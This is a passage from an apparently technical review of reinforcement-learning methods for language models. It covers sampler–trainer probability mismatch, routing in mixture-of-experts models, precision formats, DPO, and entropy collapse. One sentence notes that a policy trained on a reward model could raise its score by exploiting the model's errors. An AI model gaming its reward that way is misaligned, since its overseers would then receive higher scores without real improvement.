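Spans with a fixed number of tokens can also cut a phrase in half. Chai and colleagues tried ending spans at grammatical boundaries, which raised the dialogue score from 1.55 to 1.64 but lowered the summary score from 1.40 to 1.37. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which also trains on preferences, argues that predefined spans are too coarse to adapt to meaning. *HISPO* (2026) instead uses entropy to divide a response into segments, each with its own ratio.

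For agents that use tools, the end of a turn is a more natural boundary. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) computes one geometric-mean ratio for each turn, which consists of reasoning and the action that follows it. It averages over the tokens in a turn and then over the turns, so a long turn counts no more than a short one. Every turn still gets the same advantage from the final answer, so a mistaken search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one. The Workflow-R1 search agent answered 50.7% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for an earlier agent trained with GRPO. The two agents also had different tools, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the ratio.

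### Choices in recent open models

Recent open models are trained with different definitions of the action. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that they used GSPO's response-level ratios for Qwen3. MiniMax's 2026 report on its M2 models still describes training with CISPO, which keeps a separate ratio for each token. GLM-5's final training stage, from 2026, gives each token its own advantage, which comes from a teacher model instead of preference scores.

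The case for response-level ratios is also weaker for the short responses in the preference experiments. The preferred responses in Chai and colleagues' data averaged 35 tokens for summaries and 83 for dialogues. At those lengths, the full product of the alternating ratios in the earlier example would be only about 1.2 and 1.6, compared with 389 for a 1,000-token response.

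## When the sampler and the trainer disagree about a token's probability

Before the first update on a batch, every importance ratio should equal 1, because the sampler and the trainer use the same weights. But the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, even when their temperature and truncation settings match. For a few tokens the difference is very large, and Yao, Liu and colleagues found some with a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer.

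These gaps can make training collapse, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The experiments below use verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics, so they are indirect evidence about RLHF.

### Why the same weights give two probabilities

Computers round numbers to fit a fixed number of bits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Language models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, rounding to BF16 after each step. If it starts with the 1, the total stays at 1 because each 0.003 is too small to change it. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 1.0078.

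Real programs often keep running sums in 32 bits, but they still round at some point. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes cases where one program rounds an intermediate result to 16 bits and the other keeps it in 32.

Engineers also optimise the two programs differently, because only the sampler has to work token by token. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) points to the order in which attention sums its terms, the sampler's use of 8-bit storage, and merged operations that round at different points. Zhang, Ding and colleagues add that results can change with the type of chip and the number of chips that share the model.

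Even the sampler alone can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives bitwise identical results, so the chip need not be the source of randomness. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes the differences mainly to varying batch size. The sampler processes many requests together, and the batch size changes how it splits long sums into blocks.

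For a given token and set of weights, the gap is

δ = log π_trainer(a|s) − log π_sampler(a|s).

Suppose the sampler gives "afraid" a probability of 0.242 and the trainer gives it 0.300. Then δ is 0.215, and the trainer's probability is e^0.215, or 1.24, times the sampler's. The full importance ratio includes this factor:

π_trainer,new / π_sampler,old = (π_trainer,new / π_trainer,old) × e^δ.

The first factor measures what training changed, and the second measures the disagreement between the sampler and the trainer. For this reason, the training library verl uses three separate policies in its formulas. If the advantage for "afraid" were positive, a full ratio of 1.24 would exceed PPO's usual upper bound of 1.2 and remove the token's gradient before any update.

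### Training with a sampler that matches exactly

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact and the trainer run the same model code and add numbers in a fixed order that does not depend on batch size.

With an ordinary sampler, the average gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for a token was small, but the largest gap in a batch could be close to 1. In one response, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave its highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

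To test how such gaps affect training, the researchers used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used sampler. After step 280, the vLLM run's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also more stable with VeXact.

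### Two ways to get the old probability

GRPO usually makes several updates per batch, so it needs each token's old probability for the ratio. The trainer can recompute it before the first update, or it can take the value that the sampler recorded, which researchers call bypass. The researchers tried both with the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Sampler | Source of the old probability | Training reward |
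|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |
| VeXact | Either, since they are identical | Stayed around 0.93 |

VeXact also kept training stable with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

Recomputation leaves e^δ out of the ratio. The ratio for "afraid" starts at 1, as if the sampler drew the token 30% of the time instead of 24.2%. In the experiment, the resulting error differed between tokens with positive and negative advantages, so it skewed the updates instead of just adding noise. Estimates of the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a common warning sign, stayed close to those in the VeXact run for about 700 steps, even as the reward fell. Those estimates compared two of the trainer's own probabilities, so they could not include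 δ.

Bypass uses the correct old probability, but the trainer still computes the new probability and the gradient, so an update that makes a token more likely in the trainer can make it less likely in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a test on grade-school mathematics problems, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising because updates on other tokens can also move a probability the wrong way.

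One repair is to recompute the old probability and then multiply the update by the missing factor. Yao and colleagues proposed a capped version, truncated importance sampling, in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*:

weight = min(e^δ, C).

With C at 2, the weight for "afraid" is 1.24. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the sampler and 0.10 in the trainer would have an exact weight of 10, which the cap lowers to 2. Like CISPO's cap, this cap adds some bias but reduces noise.

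Another fix is to drop a whole response if the accumulated gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities is too large. In the VeXact experiments, combining this kind of rejection with truncated weights came close to the matched run. Rejection worked better when it was based on the gap between the two programs than when it was based on how far training had moved the policy.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

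A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the fully connected network in a transformer layer with many smaller networks, the experts. For each token, a router computes a logit s for every expert and selects the K experts with the highest logits. The layer's output is

Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

with both sums over the selected experts. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight.

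Suppose a router selects two of four experts, and its logits in the sampler are 2.000, 1.500, 1.499 and 0.300. It selects the first two experts, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If rounding in the trainer reverses the order of the second and third logits, which differ by only 0.001, the router selects the third expert instead of the second. The token's ratio may then be far from 1, even if training has not changed the policy.

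Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the sampler and the trainer choose different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B write answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the answers through the trainer. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

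Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the source of the largest gaps. They compared the log-probabilities of likely next tokens in the two programs and counted differences above 0.5:

| Model and position | Share of differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| No experts | 0.003% |
| With experts, same routing in all 24 layers | 4.5% |
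| With experts, different routing in at least one layer | 10.4% |
| With experts, different routing in seven or more layers | 18.5% |

Routing at the current token does not explain the whole difference between the models. Earlier tokens may have gone through different experts, and attention carries their effects forward. The comparison also shows only a correlation. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of routing directly, though on another model. When they forced the trainer to use the sampler's experts, the KL divergence fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075.

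### Replaying routes and discounting shifted ones

Ma and colleagues call their method rollout routing replay, or R3. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes the experts' weights from its own router logits, so the router can keep learning.

They trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. The table gives the best average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, along with the step at which training collapsed, if it did:

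| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2% (step 60) | 61.7% (step 105) |
| GRPO with truncated weights | 66.2% (step 105) | 69.2% |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with both | 70.1% | 69.2% |

Replay prevented collapse in both models, and adding truncated weights did not help further. In the fine-tuned model's collapsed GRPO run, the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after step 60. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. With eight updates per batch, GRPO with replay scored 68.1%, while GSPO, which uses one ratio per response, scored 66.8%.

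Replay has a drawback if the trainer's router would now select different experts. *PR2* (2026) notes that fixed routes may keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active after later updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the gradient.

Routing can also change because training has changed the weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, address this with router-shift policy optimization (RSPO). For each token, RSPO computes

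γ = exp(−average of |log r_new − log r_old|),

where r is the router's score for an expert, and the average covers all layers and the experts that the old policy selected. If the scores have not changed, γ is 1. An average change of 0.1 gives 0.90. RSPO multiplies the token's clipped ratio by γ, with a lower limit so that no token loses almost all its weight.

The method then takes a geometric mean over the response. In the formula, this spreads each token's discount across the whole response. (The printed formula would also increase the weight of responses with negative advantages, but the paper's code lowers the weight in both cases.)

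RSPO averaged 77.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly ahead of GSPO at 76.4% and further ahead of GRPO at 71.5%. In the same paper's tests on a 385-million-parameter model, freezing the router, copying the old router's logits and reusing the old policy's expert choices all failed to make training satisfactorily stable. These failures do not contradict the R3 results, because R3 takes its routes from the sampler. RSPO does not remove the disagreement between the sampler and the trainer, because γ is 1 before the first update on a batch regardless of the sampler's probabilities.

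### Using more precise numbers

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute most of the gap to BF16. They recommend FP16, an older format that also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision and fewer for range.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.0010 |
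| Largest number | About 3 × 10³⁸ | About 66,000 |

For logits near 20, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a rounding difference of one step changes a token's odds by 13%, compared with 1.6% in FP16. When Qi and colleagues compared whole responses, the gap between the sampler and the trainer was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training library, and then collapsed. Truncated importance weights raised the peak to 82% or 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Rejecting whole responses kept training stable but slow, with a peak of 95%. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%, and a plain policy gradient with exact importance weights worked about as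 well as more elaborate methods.

A narrower change is to compute only the output layer in 32 bits, as MiniMax did for its M1 model. This removes rounding in the final logits but not errors already in the hidden state. Ma and colleagues say this eases the instability, but Qi and colleagues cite later work in which it did not prevent collapse.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 outputs from a 1.1-billion-parameter model that always took the most probable token, in a test without reinforcement learning. The outputs diverged on 30 of 100 prompts because the top tokens had nearly equal scores in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision eliminated 22 of the 30 divergences.

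Raising the precision of only the sampler or only the trainer does not always bring their probabilities closer together. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) concludes that higher precision is not a safe default for matching a BF16 reference. In Qi and colleagues' tests, however, a more precise sampler helped a BF16 trainer.

### Comparing the remedies

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap on the importance weight treats confident and uncertain tokens inconsistently. They measure the disagreement as ε, the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, and show that

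e^δ = p + (1 − p) e^ε,

where p is the trainer's probability. If ε is 1, the weight is 1.86 for a token with p at 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p at 0.99. The spread of ε hardly depended on p in their measurements, so they put the limit on ε instead. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps the weight at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 2.15 for the uncertain token and 1.02 for the confident one.

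They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
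| Rejecting whole responses | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Dropping tokens with extreme weights (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average for every model, but its lead over the next-best method was about the same as the variation between runs. The comparison does not include routing replay.

FP16 gave almost no improvement here, unlike in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Their mixture-of-experts runs all combined FP16 with a correction to the weights, which may explain part of the difference. FP16 also does not ensure that the sampler and the trainer select the same experts.

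The remedies differ in cost as well:

| Remedy | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | No loss of speed, but the trainer must rescale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero |
| 32-bit sampler with a BF16 trainer | Stable, but sampling takes nearly three times as long |
| Batch-invariant code | Slower sums, and the trainer must use matching code to close the gap |
| Truncated weights | An extra trainer pass, about 25% of training cost, unless the trainer already recomputes old probabilities |
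| Rejecting whole responses | Discards data and slows learning |
| Routing replay | 3.45% more time per token and up to 2.5 gigabytes of extra memory per machine |

The time and memory figures come from Qi and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues. Replay only helps models with experts, and it needs little storage per response. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training framework, the replay record contains one 32-bit integer per token, layer and selected expert. For 10,000 tokens in a model with 48 layers and eight selected experts, the record takes up about 15 megabytes.

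### Improving the sampler's policy directly

Corrected weights still aim to improve the trainer's policy, although Aghajohari and colleagues argued that the sampler's policy is the one that matters. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, turn the objection into an algorithm. They write μ for the sampler's policy, π for the trainer's and J for average reward, and split the sampler's improvement into three parts:

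J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)].

Suppose an update raises the trainer's average reward from 0.62 to 0.66 but lowers the sampler's from 0.60 to 0.58. The sampler's change of −0.02 is the sum of three parts: the sampler's reward minus the trainer's after the update (−0.08), the change in the trainer's reward (+0.04), and the trainer's reward minus the sampler's before the update (+0.02). Because people use the sampler's policy, the update makes the model worse for them even though it improves the trainer's policy.

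The algorithm makes an update with truncated importance weights, loads the new model weights into the sampler and generates answers to validation problems. It uses those answers to estimate J(μ_new) − J(π_new), and restores the previous model weights if the estimate is too negative. The estimate is rough, so the test lowers the risk of a bad update but does not guarantee improvement.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a sampler that used 8-bit numbers, which widens the gap. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for GRPO and 65.4% for truncated weights alone. Training stayed stable with the acceptance test, which rejected 53.5% of updates, but collapsed when the researchers rejected 67% at random, so the stability did not come only from making fewer updates. Each attempted update requires extra sampling, and a rejected one wastes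 the computation that produced it.

### What should carry over to preference rewards

The gap δ does not depend on the reward. With the same model, software and responses, training on a reward model's preference scores would produce the same rounding errors and routing changes. Replay, matching code and FP16 should therefore reduce δ by the same amount, and bypass would still push some of the sampler's probabilities in the wrong direction.

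The harm may be smaller for short responses, because gaps accumulate along a response. The VeXact experiments allowed responses of 8,192 or 20,480 tokens, far longer than the summaries and dialogue replies in Chai and colleagues' preference data. But short responses are not necessarily safe. In one of Yu and colleagues' measurements, answers averaged about 128 tokens, and CIS improved that model's accuracy by nearly 4 points over no correction.

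δ can also affect training through the KL penalty that RLHF often includes. Suppose the policy and the reference model are still identical, but the code takes the policy's log-probability from the sampler and the reference model's from the trainer. With β at 0.15, "afraid" would receive a bonus of 0.032 only because of the numerical difference between the sampler and the trainer. Computing both log-probabilities in the trainer avoids this. The penalty may also help keep training stable, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments with an outdated sampler.

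The gains in reward are the least likely to transfer to training with a reward model. When the VeXact run reached 0.753, the policy was solving more problems. A sampler that matches the trainer should also make it easier to raise a reward model's score, but the policy could raise it partly by exploiting the model's errors. Only new human comparisons could show how much of the gain people would notice.

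## How training changes the spread of the probabilities

Even when the sampler and the trainer agree, reinforcement learning can concentrate a policy's probability on a few responses. If the objective includes a KL penalty, a formula gives the distribution that training moves the policy toward. Without a penalty, the policy often keeps narrowing until it has almost no randomness.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

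For a single prompt, the objective is the average score minus the penalty:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over every response y.

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives the ideal policy introduced earlier, π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

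J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so π_opt is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL from reference | Entropy |
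|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Best for β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.001 |

With β at 1, training should make the policy more random, because the reward is higher for responses to which the reference model gives low probability. With β at 0.1, almost all the probability goes to C. A policy that always gave C would have a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30, so this policy has moved about as far toward C as it can.

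The reference model still matters when β is small. A response with a reference probability of one in a million must score 13.8β higher than the alternatives to become as likely as all of them together, which is 13.8 points when β is 1 and 1.38 points when β is 0.1.

The penalty also splits into two parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus alone therefore has only part of the penalty's effect.

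### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It uses the same formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

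loss = −log σ(β (d_chosen − d_rejected)),

where d is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. DPO can then train the policy directly on stored comparisons. It needs no reward model or critic, and the policy does not have to write any responses during training.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the polite draft to the professor by 2 and lowered that of the curt draft by 1. The difference between these changes is 3, so the policy implies that 57% of people would choose the polite draft, since σ(0.1 × 3) = 0.57. The loss is 0.55.

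Suppose the changes are −3 and −10 instead. The gap is 7, the implied share rises to 67%, and the loss falls to 0.40, but the polite draft is 20 times less likely than it was before training.

In practice, DPO tends to push the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers in connection with this tendency and proposes changes to the loss to prevent it.

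### Why the preferred response can become less likely

If each response had its own logit, a DPO step would raise the chosen response's logit and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response would always become more likely. But in a neural network, the two responses depend on the same weights, so making the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

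Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r

rejected: g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r.

If a network has only two weights, and the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities are (1, 0) and (2, 0.5), a DPO update changes the chosen response's log-probability by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one's by 2 − 4.25 = −2.25. The gap widens by 1.25, which is the aim of DPO, but both responses become less likely.

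*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the chosen response can lose probability when it is similar to the rejected one. In its example, the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. The decline probably comes late because the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to grow as the token becomes less likely, which gives the rejected response more influence later in training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that training can keep improving the objective by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response.

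Responses that appear in several comparisons can also lose probability. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability when it wins comparisons more often than the current policy implies. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the policy implies a 70% win rate.

A drop in a preferred response's probability is not always a fault. In the three-response example, people would prefer B to A, yet the best policy for β = 0.1 cuts B's probability from 0.3 to 0.0001 because C is even better. The danger is that the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, because DPO drops a constraint and allows solutions that RLHF would rule out.

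### Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they used the same comparisons to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. The table gives the average score over six categories of tests:

| Dataset | Source | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
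| StackExchange | Web | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, the two safety scores were less than a point apart. The choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO's average varied by more than 6 points between datasets.

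*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained on HH-RLHF with DPO and with GRPO plus a reward model, tracking how far each moved from the reference model. The DPO policy kept getting better at predicting preferences in held-out pairs as its KL divergence grew, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. The GRPO policy's reward and win rate rose together over the range tested.

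When the KL divergence was small, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence. He et al. attribute this to the source of each method's training signal. DPO learns directly from human choices, but only about stored responses, while GRPO learns about the policy's own responses from an imperfect reward model.

Their method, Ultra-DPO, combines the two approaches. It adds a term that samples new responses from the policy and uses β₁ log(π/π_ref) as their reward, minus a KL penalty with its own weight, β₂. The extra gradient is proportional to

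(β₁ − β₂) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ∇log π(y|x).

If β₁ is larger than β₂, the extra term reinforces responses that training has already made more likely. He and colleagues report better results than DPO, PPO and GRPO across several benchmarks. But the term contains no new human judgements, so it could also reinforce a mistake DPO has made.

### Why entropy falls during training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model's entropy often falls to almost zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its average entropy per token began at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps, and soon approached zero. Entropy fell in much the same way with one update per batch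 as with eight, so reusing old data was not the main cause.

The derivative of entropy with respect to a logit explains the fall. A small change Δz in the logits changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a|s) [log π(a|s) + H] Δz_a = −Cov(log π(a|s), Δz_a).

For a small update, the change in entropy H is approximately −Σ p(log p + H)Δz, where p is a token's probability and Δz is the change in its logit. The sum is the covariance between log-probability and logit change, because the average log-probability is −H. Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. An average policy-gradient update changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether the likely tokens also have high advantages.

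In the reply to the professor, "sorry" has a probability of 0.659, "afraid" 0.242 and "late" 0.099, which gives an entropy of 0.847. If "sorry" scores 1.5, "afraid" 2.5 and "late" 0.5, an average update with a step size of 0.5 raises the entropy to 0.865. If "sorry" scores 2.5 and "afraid" 1.5 instead, an average update with the same step size lowers the entropy to 0.782.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a threshold for an update to a single logit. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.43 here, and raises entropy if it is below. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, summarise the four cases:

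| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that these effects do not cancel in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero within each group. They found that the model gives higher probabilities to its successful responses than to its failed ones, so rewarding the successes lowers entropy by more than penalising the failures raises it. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, training only on successes made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on failures kept it high.

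### The law linking entropy and performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve during training without measures to preserve entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero.

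According to a 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, the experiments covered 11 models from four families and used no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. These figures fit the formula. If entropy starts at 0.30 and falls by 73% to 0.081, exp(H) falls from 1.350 to 1.084, which is 76% of the way to 1.

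*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a similar relation from theory, but only under restrictive assumptions, including a particular learning-rate schedule. Chen and colleagues, who adjust PPO's clipping bounds to each token's probability, cite a result that helps explain the ceiling. Without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most 2H, where H is the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost no gradient to learn from.

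Tests of the covariance explanation have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy. Hao and colleagues tested the same estimate on individual tokens in three models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and each token's context, had correlations of about 0.4. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found weak correlations, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

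Yu, Li and Wu (2026) got a much better result in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. Excluding failed runs, their covariance estimate correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. They computed it over the whole vocabulary, so the likely explanation for the difference is that the covariance formula is sound but the advantages of sampled tokens are a poor guide to how the logits change.

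They also found that entropy does not show which training method is best. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods. With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero early on, but the models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Models trained with other methods kept more entropy but did not score higher. The fitted law may therefore describe a typical run without showing that a method with higher entropy will do better. They ran each method only once per model, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better.

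Lower entropy does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to solve more problems. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for their own confidence, without checking any answers. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from better instruction-following, not better reasoning.

### Keeping entropy from collapsing

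Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that target the few tokens with the largest covariances. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, including results for DAPO's higher upper clipping bound:

| Method | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
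| Higher upper bound | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Training with Clip-Cov can be unstable. In Yu and colleagues' run with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The model had begun to keep writing until it reached the length limit, usually without giving a final answer in the required form.

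Xu and colleagues instead balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. They multiply the updates that raise it by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the estimated effects cancel. If a batch would raise entropy by 0.3 through some tokens and lower it by 0.9 through others, λ is 0.5 and both effects become 0.45. This works with a single update per batch, when PPO's clipping has no effect.

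Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which responses to train on. Their method, Entrocraft, drops responses with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range and responses with negative advantages when it is above the range. The best schedule they tried started with high entropy and lowered it slowly and linearly. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and performance kept improving for up to four times as long.

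Hao and colleagues found that giving larger advantages to high-entropy tokens as a remedy for entropy collapse can speed up the collapse. Updates to those tokens change entropy the most, so if entropy is already falling, larger updates make it fall faster.

All these results come from training with verifiable rewards, often without a KL penalty. The covariance formula also applies to a learned preference reward, but the KL penalty in RLHF changes which policy is optimal. Unless β is very small or one response scores far above the rest, that policy keeps some randomness.

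### Diversity and calibration

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with training on demonstrations alone. The RLHF policies handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their responses to the same prompt were much less varied.

More recent measurements separate useful variety from errors. A policy that stops giving wrong answers will have lower entropy without losing useful variety. Yu and colleagues therefore grouped correct solutions by strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategies' shares. If a model uses three strategies 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, the effective number is 2.8. If training changes the shares to 90%, 5% and 5%, the effective number falls to 1.5, even though all three strategies remain possible.

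The effective number fell in every trained model with a reported value. Failed responses also had higher token entropy than successful ones, so part of the overall fall in entropy was probably due to the models making fewer errors. The narrowing matters if a user wants several attempts at a problem. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, DAPO had the highest accuracy on MATH500, 77.2%, when each model gave only its most likely answer. But with 64 attempts per problem, DAPO solved 92.6% of the problems, while two other methods solved 94.0% and 94.8%.

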